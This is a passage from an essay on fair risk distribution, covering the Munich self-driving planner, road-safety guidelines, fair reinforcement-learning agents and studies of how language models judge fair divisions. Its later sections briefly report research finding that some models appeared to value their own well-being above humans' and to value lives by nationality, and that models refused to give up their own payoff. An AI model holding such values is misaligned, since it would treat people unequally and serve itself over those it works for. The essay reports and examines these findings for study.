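Over ten million such manoeuvres, the narrow gap would seriously injure 80 people, all of them cyclists. The wide gap would injure 100 people, of whom 20 would be cyclists. The narrow gap therefore has the lower total risk, but the wide gap distributes risk more equally.

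The term for the worst off also favours the narrow gap, although that option gives one person twice the risk that anyone has under the other option. The term compares the worst possible injuries and ignores their probabilities. Harsanyi objected to this feature of maximin, whereas Leben's rule took probabilities into account.

The term for the worst off can also outweigh the others, so giving the principles equal weights is very different from giving them equal influence. If all the weights are 1, total risk and equality together favour the wide gap by 3.33 in a million, while the term for the worst off favours the narrow gap by 0.3, or 300,000 in a million. Geisslinger and colleagues introduced the exponent γ to deal with this, because raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller. But in this example, the wide gap comes out ahead only if γ is above 18.

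The maximum acceptable risk might determine what the car does, whatever the weights are. If the limit is 5 in a million, the narrow gap is invalid because the cyclist's risk exceeds the limit, so the car leaves a wide gap. If the limit is 3 in a million, the car has to stay behind her.

Now suppose the oncoming driver is speeding, and the planner sets his *r* at 0.6. In the preprint's formulas, J_B divides by the number of road users and J_R does not. His risk of 4 then adds 1.33 to the cost of the wide gap and subtracts 2.4, so putting him in more danger would lower the cost. Geisslinger and colleagues say that their formula prevents this, so presumably J_R needs the same division. With it, the discount is 0.8 and the adjusted total for the wide gap falls to 2.53, slightly below the total for the narrow one. The driver's speeding therefore shifts the comparison of total risk in the cyclist's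 favour.

Dividing by the number of road users has the odd effect of making the same danger count for less when bystanders are nearby. If the planner also counts seven people standing safely on the pavement, the total-risk cost of the narrow gap falls from 2.67 to 0.8 in a million and the equality cost from 5.33 to 1.6. The cyclist is in as much danger as before, and the cost assigned to lost time hasn't changed, so the car will now endanger her more readily to save a few seconds. Geisslinger and colleagues divide to keep the costs on the same scale in every scene. An undivided sum would fit better with the idea that a person's risk matters equally wherever she is.

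### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The "selfish" planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and the "standard" planner ignored risk. The scenarios covered cities, country roads and highways in the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous.

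Because most risks were close to zero under all three planners, the team looked at the 100 highest risk values for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk were safer for every group than the standard one. The ethical planner was about as safe for its own passengers as the selfish planner and much safer for other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists. It shifted some risk to the car, but the car's risk rose by less than the risk to pedestrians and cyclists fell. Pedestrians and cyclists still had the highest risks, because a collision injures them more severely.

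The simulated accidents gave a less clear result, with similar total harm to other road users under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but the clearest evidence for the ethical planner still comes from its own estimates of risk, which it was designed to reduce.

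The experiment also left out responsibility, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. The team gave the other principles equal weights. They leave it to society to choose better weights, and plan to ask road users what they prefer.

A bigger gap, on the question of whether machines need a principle of distribution, is that none of the three planners minimised only total risk. A planner that did would also have protected cyclists far better than the selfish one, because it would have counted their injuries. The results are good evidence that a car should consider the people outside it, but they do not show that the terms for equality and the worst off improve on a plain sum of risks.

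All of this took place on a computer. In February 2023 the Technical University of Munich said the team would next test the software on the street in a research vehicle called EDGAR. The university also said that no algorithm can guarantee traffic without accidents (TUM, 2023).

### What the German and European guidelines ask for

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up 20 rules for self-driving cars. Authorities should license the cars only if the cars can be expected to do less harm than human drivers. The cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. They must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. In an unavoidable accident, they must not distinguish between people by age, gender or physical or mental constitution. People who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice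 those who do not.

The commission also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, but says that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These statements seem to conflict, but the commission explains that a general program is set before anyone knows who the victims will be. If the program reduces every road user's risk equally, it was in the interest of even those it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which injures a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

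This is a version of the argument that introducing safer cars sacrifices nobody, but with the stricter condition that everyone must benefit in equal measure. A program that halved the risk for passengers and cut it by a tenth for cyclists would be in everyone's interest but would not meet that condition. "Equal measure" is also ambiguous. If passengers start with a risk of 10 and cyclists with 40, halving both risks takes 5 from the passengers and 20 from the cyclists, while taking 5 from each leaves the passengers at 5 and the cyclists at 35. The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can save only some of them.

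In 2020, an expert group convened by the European Commission went further, in recommendations that Geisslinger and colleagues set out to follow. It asked that every new model of self-driving car do no more harm than conventional driving, and that no category of road user face greater risk. Lower average harm would not be enough, and cleaner air or lighter traffic could not make up for additional injuries.

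The group also wanted to correct existing inequalities. Researchers would compare each category's share of the harm with its share of time spent on the road. If cyclists accounted for 5% of the hours and 15% of the deaths, for example, regulators could require cars to slow down near them or give them more space. Other road users might then have less space, as long as the total harm to them did not rise. The wide gap in the example above protects the cyclist by adding to the risk of two other people, so it would fail this condition unless cars made up for the added risk elsewhere.

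The European group treats a dilemma as an extreme case of managing risk. If a car has followed the principles of fair risk distribution throughout, and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma, its behaviour is acceptable by default. This sensibly avoids writing a separate rule for every possible crash, but it is hard to reconcile with the German rule about age. The group suggests that cars could be more careful around young children because their movements are hard to predict. Slowing down near a school is different from choosing to hit an adult instead of a child, but if behaviour in a crash follows from behaviour before it, somebody still has to decide where the extra caution ends.

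### New rules in 2026

The British government put fairness between road users into a draft legal standard in June 2026. Its consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes ten safety principles for deciding whether a self-driving car may use public roads. One is that the cars should improve road safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to any group of road users. Another requires them to interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision.

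The government explains that better safety overall should not come at the expense of any group. The draft is weaker than that, because it seems to allow an increase in a group's risk as long as the increase is proportionate. It also sets no numerical targets, because the government thought early fleets would be too small to show whether a car had met them. Checking a rule about groups takes even more data than checking a rule about total injuries, since each group suffers only some of the injuries. The consultation closed on 9 September, and according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the final statement should go before Parliament in 2027.

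International rules put more weight on the overall level of safety. A new United Nations regulation requires manufacturers to show that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk, to have their safety management audited, and to keep monitoring the cars on the road (UN News, 2026). According to a United Nations notice (2026), the draft reached the Secretary-General on 28 July and will count as adopted unless countries block it within six months. The regulation's general standard is a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver presumably gives cyclists enough room, but the standard does not specify how much danger she may create for oncoming traffic in doing so.

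### What people want

The best-known surveys ask about crashes in which someone is certain to die. In 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States. In one survey, 76% of 182 respondents thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people were reluctant to buy such a car. Asked how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, respondents gave a median answer of 59 out of 100 if the government did not regulate how cars made these choices, and 21 if it required cars to minimise deaths.

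The Moral Machine, an online game whose results appeared in 2018, collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Players chose whom a car with failed brakes should kill. They most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, though these preferences varied considerably between cultures. The players were volunteers, not a representative sample. A car that followed their preference for the young would break the German rule against distinguishing people by age.

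Neither result is much help in deciding how wide a gap to leave, because a person who would not die for ten strangers might still happily accept an extra risk of 4 in a million to lower a cyclist's risk by 6 in a million.

Later studies used probabilities of harm instead of certain deaths. In two experiments with 1,638 participants, published in 2019, Björn Meder and colleagues described a car that could stay in its lane or swerve, with some chance of hitting someone either way. Participants changed their judgements with the probabilities, but regarded braking in the lane as a reasonable default even when it did not minimise the expected loss. When an accident happened, they also judged braking in the lane less harshly than swerving.

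In a representative survey in Germany, published in 2024, Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl gave people an interactive picture of a road and asked where a self-driving car should position itself in ordinary traffic. Participants did more than minimise the chance of a collision, and they were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. This suggests that buyers might accept a fair planner more readily than Bonnefon's results imply. However, Suryana and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Liu and Liu in which participants favoured cars programmed to protect their occupants at all costs.

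Such studies could help set the planner's weights, but they can't settle them alone. Most respondents may be drivers, and it would be odd if cyclists' protection depended on how many cyclists took part. Even if every respondent preferred equality, the designers would still have to choose γ, which members of the public are unlikely to have a view about.

### Does a lower total reach everyone?

In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) warns that a system designed to minimise crashes could shift danger from the people inside vehicles to the people outside them. For example, if injuries to car occupants fell from 90 to 10 while injuries to cyclists rose from 10 to 15, total injuries would fall by 75%, but cyclists would be 50% more likely to be hurt.

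Waymo's record up to January 2025 looks nothing like this. *Automated vehicles* quotes the company's own research on 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven by then with nobody behind the wheel:

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Crashes causing serious injury | 85% |
| Crashes injuring pedestrians | 92% |
| Crashes injuring cyclists | 82% |
| Crashes injuring motorcyclists | 82% |

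A study of insurance claims that used Waymo's data also found a reduction, with 92% fewer claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles.

These are large improvements for the people Hölzer worries about. The percentages for cyclists and motorcyclists are uncertain because such crashes are rare. The comparison also depends on choosing human drivers who face similar roads and weather. Waymo's results in American cities may not carry over to places with far more bicycles. But on these figures, Waymo easily passes the European group's test that no category of road user should be worse off.

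An automated driver that never gets tired, drunk or distracted will hit fewer people of every kind, even without a formula for fairness. In ordinary traffic, better driving may therefore do more for pedestrians and cyclists than any adjustment of the weights in a planner.

Whether self-driving cars make the roads more equal depends on how equality is measured. Suppose that human drivers injure 30 cyclists and 10 car occupants per million hours each group spends on the road. If self-driving cars cut both figures by 82%, to 5.4 cyclists and 1.8 occupants, the difference between the groups falls from 20 to 3.6, and the equality term in the Munich planner would show a large improvement. But cyclists are still three times as likely to get hurt, so a regulator who compares each group's share of the harm with its share of the hours would see no change.

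## Fairness in agents that learn

The designers of the Munich planner wrote down how a car should weigh one person's risk against another's. A machine that learns has no such formula unless it acquires one in training. Its designers choose what it practises on and what it is rewarded for, and then have to find out what it learned.

Researchers can assess a machine's fairness from its stated judgments, its choices between described options, or its behavior when its own actions change people's situations. These can differ, as they do in people. A simulated robot that picks berries provides evidence only of behavior. Most fairness tests of language models measure stated judgments or choices, which are weaker evidence of how the models would behave as agents.

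### From one reward to several

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect as much reward as it can in the long run.

If the agent serves several people, its designers can give it a separate reward for each person at each step. The simplest way to train it is to maximise the sum of these rewards. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaces the sum with a social welfare function, so that the agent learns to maximise expected welfare. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already used the rank-weighted sum as the welfare function, because it rises whenever one user gains and no one else loses, treats users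 alike and satisfies the Pigou–Dalton condition.

In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two objectives in a simulated field of 10 by 10 squares with patches of apples, melons, berries and wheat. Melons bring a higher reward but regrow slowly, while wheat brings a lower reward and regrows fast. Each crop counts as a user, whose well-being is the reward the agent has collected from it. The team used three common learning algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN.

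| Algorithm and objective | Total reward | Reward from the worst-off crop |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, plain sum | 700 | 0.01 |
| PPO, rank-weighted sum | 483 | 52 |
| A2C, plain sum | 600 | 0.01 |
| A2C, rank-weighted sum | 614 | 0.00 |
| DQN, plain sum | 530 | 0.09 |
| DQN, rank-weighted sum | 619 | 0.05 |

With the plain sum, PPO harvested one crop and practically ignored the other three. With the rank-weighted sum it spread its effort, at the cost of 31% of the total. But A2C and DQN had the same fair objective and went on neglecting at least one crop almost completely. An agent that learns by trial and error may settle on a habit that works tolerably well and never discover a fairer one, so choosing the right welfare function doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. (Nobody wrongs wheat by leaving it in the field. The experiment tests whether the training works, and the crops are stand-ins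 for people.)

The main proposal of Siddique and colleagues is to correct an agent after training. They leave its policy alone and add a second network, which estimates how much each action would raise welfare by the end of the run. The corrected agent then chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to

π(*a*) × e^(Q(*a*)/β)

where π(*a*) is the original probability, Q(*a*) is the estimated gain in welfare and β sets how closely the agent sticks to its old habits. Suppose the original agent picks the selfish action 90% of the time and the fair one 10%, and the second network multiplies the odds of the fair action by 20. The corrected agent picks the fair action 69% of the time.

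This is attractive for a company that sells one agent to many clients with different ideas of fairness. It worked well in a simulation of two endangered species, sea otters and the abalones they eat, where the corrected agents protected the scarcer species better than agents trained on the fair objective from the start. It did very little in the field of crops, where the corrected PPO agent collected more in total (804) but its worst-off crop still got only 0.03. This may be because the formula multiplies the original agent's odds of picking the fair action. If those odds are one in 10,000, multiplying them by 20 raises them to only about 0.2%.

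### Fairness over time

A welfare function can score each step separately or score everything people have received so far, and the two methods often rank options differently. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example with two users and rank weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The first user has already received 10 and the second nothing. The agent can now give 10 to the second user or 5 to each.

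| | 10 to the second user | 5 to each |
|---|---|---|
| Score for this step alone | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 5 |
| Totals so far | 10 and 10 | 15 and 5 |
| Score for the totals | 10 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 |

An agent that tries to be fair at each step splits the reward evenly and leaves the second user permanently 10 behind. To do better, it has to know how much each user has already received. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the current situation contains everything relevant to the choice, so designers have to add each user's running total to what the agent observes.

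*Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) distinguishes several kinds of fairness by when the totals are checked, using the example of sharing out doughnuts among three people. Suppose an agent hands out twelve doughnuts one at a time, either by taking turns or by giving four to Ann, then four to Ben, then four to Carol. *Long-term fairness* depends only on the final totals, which are equal under both methods. *Anytime fairness* must hold after every doughnut. If it requires equal numbers, no agent can satisfy it, because the first doughnut can't be shared equally without cutting it up. *Periodic fairness* must hold at regular intervals. With a check after every third doughnut, taking turns passes all four checks and the other method passes only the last.

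The interval over which fairness is measured is a moral choice as much as a technical one. A clinic that sees every group of patients equally often over a year may still have kept one group waiting until October. An agent with a very long memory, however, could go on compensating somebody for a slight that no longer matters to them. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) favours giving benefits less weight the older they are. If each step back in time counts for 90% of the one after it, a benefit from ten steps ago counts for about a third of its original value. The designer therefore answers Parfit's question about whole lives and present needs by setting a discount rate.

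When outcomes depend on chance, the choice between ex ante and ex post fairness arises again. Siddique, Li and Cao prove that a policy with some randomness can be fairer than any deterministic policy, but their proof depends on scoring expected outcomes, which is the ex ante view.

In the work on crops, Siddique and colleagues also say that the welfare score should be applied to expected outcomes. But they reward their second network for changes in the welfare score during a run, and these add up to the score of that run's actual outcome. Averaging those scores over many runs gives the ex post view. They treat the two views as equivalent, which is correct when outcomes don't depend on chance but not in general. A designer could easily make the same mistake and get an agent that follows a different standard of fairness from the one intended.

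### Berries for the worst off

Agents that learn alongside each other can also develop shared habits, or norms. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024) studied whether a maximin reward would make those norms fairer. They presented the work at a conference in 2025 under the name RAWL·E.

Four agents live on a grid with twelve berries. They can move, pick up berries, eat them or throw them to one another. An agent loses health at every step, gains health by eating, and dies if its health reaches zero. In the "allotment" version, each agent may harvest only its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. In the "capabilities" version, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees, and short agents can reach only those on the ground.

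The baseline agents earn rewards for finding and eating berries, for surviving, and also for throwing berries to others. The maximin agents earn slightly less for finding and eating. In addition, they gain 0.4 whenever an action improves the position of the worst-off agent, and lose 0.4 whenever they could have improved it and did something else. For a healthy agent holding a berry, with a neighbour who is the worst off, the immediate rewards are:

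| | Baseline agent | Maximin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eats the berry | 1.0 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Throws it to the neighbour | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |

The extra reward reverses the agent's preference, but the agent does not strictly follow maximin. It still weighs the worst-off agent's position against its own rewards, and it gets the same reward for a tiny improvement in that position as for a large one. Eating and throwing would tie at 0.4 without the 0.5 that both kinds of agent get for throwing.

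Woodgate and colleagues ran each society 2,000 times, for up to 50 steps. They measured an agent's well-being as the time it could survive on its current health and berries. These are the averages for the allotments:

| | Baseline | Maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini index, 0 = equal) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
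| Berries eaten by the worst-off agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Length of a run, in steps | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The maximin agents more often learned norms of sharing, such as throwing a berry when one is in good health and a neighbour is doing badly. The worst-off agent's well-being improved by far more than the variation between runs. The increase in the number of berries that agent ate was not statistically significant, and the runs lasted only slightly longer.

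Total well-being rose along with fairness in this experiment. But the baseline agents were each looking after themselves, not trying to maximise the total. Agents that did try to maximise it might well have learned to throw berries too, because a berry does more good for an agent that is about to die. Like the test of the Munich planner, the experiment shows that agents should care about others, but not whether they should care about the worst off in particular.

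In *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate (2025) describes PriENE, a later design that combines several moral principles in each agent. In another berry-harvesting world, societies of these agents were fairer and more sustainable than those that used a single principle.

### Trolleys on a grid

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 small worlds for testing whether learning agents respect moral priorities. Most are variations on the trolley problem. The agent is a robot that has to reach a goal square. On the way, it can pull levers that redirect trolleys, or push people, animals and other robots. It gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses one point per step, and loses 100 if it comes to harm. A separate score measures morality.

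That score comes from a *morality chain*, a list of norms in strict order of priority. The agent's policy gets a rating from 0 to 1 on each norm, and the score is a weighted average of these ratings. The weights are set so that a difference of 0.01 on one norm outweighs any differences on the norms below it. With two norms, for example, the weights are 200 and 1.

In one of the worlds, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. Pulling a lever diverts it towards three others, and pushing a bystander onto the track stops it at the cost of one life. The scores depend on whether the first norm is to avoid harming anyone personally or to minimise deaths:

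| | Deaths | Avoiding personal harm first | Minimising deaths first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

In the middle column, an agent that lets two more people die than necessary loses only 0.002 from its score. An agent can therefore score close to 1 while allowing a good deal of avoidable harm, and comparing scores from different chains would be a mistake.

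Rosen and colleagues report results for 14 combinations of world and moral ranking. In 12 of them, agents that learned only from the points for reaching the goal did worse than agents acting at random. In the standard trolley problem, with minimising harm to humans as the first priority, they scored 0.037, against 0.297 for random behaviour. The trained agents lost no points when strangers died, and the quickest way to the goal went past the lever. Agents acting at random sometimes pulled the lever by accident.

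The simplest method, subtracting a penalty for moral violations from the ordinary reward, performed best in all 14 combinations. It scored 0.935 in the standard trolley problem. A more elaborate algorithm, designed to keep violations below a fixed limit, scored 0.890, and another from the same family scored 0.024. Performance fell in harder worlds, where the best method scored between 0.786 and 0.834.

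*MoralityGym* tests agents on minimising harm within limits on what they may do to people. None of the four rankings of norms in its experiments includes a norm about fair distribution. An agent that always let the same person die would score as well as one that spread the danger over everybody, provided the number of deaths was the same. The framework lets researchers add a fairness norm, but its strict order of priorities would force them to put fairness wholly above or wholly below saving lives, and hardly anyone thinks either is right.

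### What language models call fair

Language models can at least answer questions about fairness. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, on ten problems from Herreiner and Puppe's 2007 study of people. Each problem involves dividing a few goods, sometimes with a little money, among two or three people who value them differently. Hosseini and Khanna asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem.

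They illustrate the possible answers with another problem of their own, which has three goods and two people. The first person values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. Throwing a good away is allowed.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Values | What is special about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | Good 2 | 45, 40 | Nobody prefers the other's share |
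| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35, 35 | Perfectly equal |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45, 65 | Best for the worst off |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80, 40 | Highest total |

The first division is *envy-free*, meaning each person values their own share at least as much as anyone else's. The last division is not, because the second person values the other's two goods at 60, more than their own share.

In the original ten problems, people produced the most equal allocation possible about four times as often as the models did. One allocation can have several of these properties, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

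| Share of answers that were | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As equal as possible | 30.7% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| Envy-free | 43.8% | 40.9% | 51.1% | 25.8% | 38.6% |
| Best for the worst off | 34.4% | 33.3% | 24.1% | 13.6% | 14.4% |
| Highest in total | 12.4% | 24.3% | 17.0% | 36.2% | 16.8% |

One problem involved dividing three goods and 5 units of money among three people. Giving each person one good can yield values of 45, 40 and 45, and giving all the money to the second person then brings everyone to 45 with nothing wasted. Of the human participants, 55% found this solution. GPT-4o gave it in 8% of its answers, Gemini in 2%, and the other two models in none.

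These models may have failed to divide the goods equally because they were bad at finding equal divisions, rather than because they gave equality little weight. According to their explanations, they went through the goods one at a time and gave each to somebody who valued it highly. This often produces a large total or an envy-free division, but hardly ever an equal one. When Hosseini and Khanna told the models that they cared about minimising inequality, GPT-4o succeeded in about 17% of its answers and the others did much worse. All four had little trouble maximising the total when told to care about that.

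A language model does not have to search for a division when it can choose one from a menu. Given four or five options in each of five problems, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama almost never picked it. Hosseini and Khanna take this to mean that GPT-4o and Claude are closer to human values when they select an answer than when they compose one.

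The details make this doubtful. In the example with two people, the equal division gives each of them 35, while the envy-free one gives them 45 and 40. Both are worse off under equality, so choosing it is levelling down. Equality also leaves everyone worse off in a problem with six goods, where three people can have 45 each, or 52, 48 and 51. Half of the human participants proposed the second division and only 9% the first. The models also proposed the second most often when they had to compose an answer. But when choosing from the menu, GPT-4o and Claude picked 45 each more than 80% of the time. They may have simply matched the word "fairest" to identical numbers, which is easy to do when the numbers are side by side.

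The models' default choices also differed from the allocations they called fair. Hosseini and Khanna repeated four of the problems without the word "fairest", asking instead for "an allocation" or for the most desirable one. All four models, which date from 2024, then tended to take the utilitarian option and maximise total welfare.

### Newer models and their own share

As of December 2026, those four models are several generations old. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. They gave each model the role of someone receiving a share, so the results show how models judge a distribution, not how they would make one.

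In a typical question, the model plays one of four pirates dividing ten items. The whole treasure is worth $236 to this pirate, who receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to him. The model is asked whether this is acceptable. A quarter of the treasure would be worth $59, so the share is *proportional*, meaning it is worth at least an equal fraction of the whole to the person who gets it. Other questions show every pirate's share and ask whether the model would keep its own or swap. Han and colleagues asked each model the same 1,500 questions that 150 people had answered.

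GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matching person 61% of the time, and the much smaller Phi-4 67% of the time. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because people disagree with one another. But the gap between the models widened when Han and colleagues compared each model's most common answer with the most common human one, which GPT-5.6-Terra matched 68% of the time and Phi-4 82%. Models that were better at reasoning did not reliably answer more like people.

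The models applied fairness criteria more strictly than people did. They readily accepted divisions that were envy-free or proportional, but were much less willing to accept ones that fell slightly short, for instance when they would have envied another pirate's share only because of a single item. People distinguished less between these cases. The pattern was similar when siblings, competitors or refugees replaced the pirates, and when disaster relief replaced the treasure.

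Models and people also differed when asked about swapping shares, a question that tests what a model chooses rather than what it says. The models were far more likely than people to accept a swap that made somebody better off and nobody worse off. But some people also accepted swaps that helped another pirate and left themselves worse off, which the models almost never did. Han and colleagues read the written reasoning of three open models and found that the standard they applied depended largely on the question. Their reasoning about whether a share was acceptable referred to proportional shares or envy, while their reasoning about swaps mostly referred to their own payoff.

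Given the same goods, the same model applies one standard when asked what is acceptable and another when making an offer, which should worry anyone who plans to check an agent's sense of fairness by asking it questions. The selfishness may not matter in a clinic's scheduling agent, which doesn't compete with the patients for appointments. But if an agent bargains for one person against others, a refusal ever to give anything up could do real damage.

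When Han and colleagues trained the small models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 on the human judgements, the models learned to give the most common answer and did not reproduce the range of opinion. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of human data. More data might fix that, but somebody would still have to decide whether an agent *should* share the majority's view of fairness. In Del Pinal and colleagues' experiments with constitutions, the ranking of moral outlooks changed outside the training cases, which is a further reason not to assume that what an agent learns from cases about treasure will carry over to medicine.

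### How many lives for one?

The most disputed findings about language models and distribution concern the value of human lives. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes drawn from a list of 500. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) summarises the method and its conclusions.

The method assumes that a model's valuation of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve. Suppose outcome A has an average value of 1 and outcome B has an average value of 0, and the difference between them varies with a standard deviation of 1. The model will then choose A about 84% of the time. Thousands of such choices can be used to estimate the average value of every outcome. If saving 10 people in one country has the same estimated value as saving 25 in another, the "exchange rate"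 is 2.5 lives in the second country for one in the first.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices fitted this picture well, and better in larger models. The results held after translation into seven languages and changes of wording. The researchers concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models. The values were unwelcome, as some models appeared to value lives differently according to nationality, or to put their own well-being above that of humans.

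Later work confirms part of this. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) includes a replication of the method on several groups of outcomes, some of them about saving people of different countries or religions. The answers were clearly not random. Within each group, saving more people almost always had a higher estimated value, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998 between the number saved and that value.

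Critics object that the choices were forced. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had GPT-4o rate the value of lives in 11 countries on two scales. On a five-point scale with a neutral middle, GPT-4o gave all 11 the same rating. On a four-point scale without the middle option, it produced a ranking. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 24 models. When the models could answer that two options were equal or that it depends, they did so on at least 48% of the questions about their stated preferences, and at least one model did so every time.

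This is a strong objection to the claim that GPT-4o believes some lives are worth more than others, but a weaker reason for reassurance. A model that valued everyone equally could also have shown it in forced choices, by favouring each country half of the time. An agent with one seat left in a helicopter cannot answer "equal". If it says that all lives matter equally but breaks every tie in favour of the same nationality, the people left behind have much the same complaint as they would against an openly partial agent. The forced and unforced questions measure different things, and the forced ones are arguably more relevant for an agent that has to act.

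A more damaging problem is that a model's exchange rates between outcomes depend on the task it is doing. Trhlik and colleagues gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same kind of choice between 50 outcomes while they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no particular task. The order of the outcomes stayed broadly the same across tasks, but the exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. A rate of two lives for one in a news article could become five for one in another task, or fall to 0.8, which reverses the judgement about whose life counts for more. Changes of wording and other incidental variations had much smaller effects, which explains why the earlier checks had not revealed the problem.

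Trhlik and colleagues found that asking a model a question without giving it a task, such as writing a video script, brings out a distinct set of preferences, not an average of those it shows when given tasks. Models in use nearly always have some job to do, so the preferences that appear without one may be the least useful for predicting their behaviour. This could be true even if a model writing a script is speaking for somebody else and shows its own values only when it has no role to play.

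The exchange rates therefore look too unstable to treat as fixed properties of a model. They may also tell us nothing about how the model acts, and the replication's full title refers to "A Utility-Behavior Gap in Large Language Models". A company that wants to know how its scheduling agent treats patients would do better to have it fill several thousand simulated calendars, vary only the patients' nationality, and count how many patients of each nationality have to wait.

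## Whether fairness belongs in the machine or in the institutions around it

Some critics think engineers should not build artificial moral agents at all. Others accept such agents but think fairness should be handled by laws, taxes and public services, not by a machine that makes one decision at a time. If either group is right, much of the work on fair planners and fair learning agents is misdirected.

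### Would a safe machine be enough?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reject the half dozen reasons researchers have given for building moral machines. One reason is to prevent harm. They point out that lawnmowers and blenders can also hurt people, but manufacturers add guards or limit where people use them, and nobody proposes giving them moral reasoning. They also argue that being unpredictable doesn't mean a machine needs moral reasoning. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may not know its next move, but this endangers nobody because it can only play Go.

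They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their other example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and tells the operator when a caller's breathing and speech suggest a heart attack. Lives may depend on Corti, but the operator still makes the decision and bears the responsibility.

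A guard on a lawnmower protects one person without taking anything from another, but ambulances have to be shared. If three callers are having heart attacks and only two ambulances are free, one caller has to wait even if all the equipment works perfectly. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins can answer that the operator should choose who waits. This is good advice as long as there is an operator with time to think, but it supports keeping people in charge of such choices and doesn't show that safe design is enough.

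Some of the machine ethicists who replied in 2019 partly agree. In the joint response by Poulsen and colleagues, Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson recommend keeping humans in the loop when people disagree about the ethics. They also want a machine's designers and builders to take the blame for its unethical behaviour. Alan Winfield, who built the rescue robots, values moral machines as scientific experiments but is sceptical about using them in the real world.

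Others doubt that people can stay in charge. Ben Byford points out that cars and stock-trading programs have to act faster than anyone could make a considered decision. Fabio Fossa argues that whether people can stay in charge depends on the task. If a task takes moral judgement when a person does it, automating the whole task hands that judgement to the machine, whatever its designers call it.

Adam Poulsen defends a middle position. He thinks a therapy dog would be better for its users if it could understand their values, and that a care robot should adapt to each patient's values. But he would allow the robot to make moral decisions only in situations its designers have chosen in advance, and only where this doesn't interfere with safety. He would not give a surgical robot the same freedom, because interrupting an operation to reconsider the ethics could injure the patient.

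Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the following case to show how hard it is to program a machine to prevent misuse. A couple have been drinking at home, an argument turns violent, and the woman tries to escape in her car. The car detects alcohol on her breath and won't start. But this lock fails because it responds only to alcohol, so the case shows the limits of very simple safety features.

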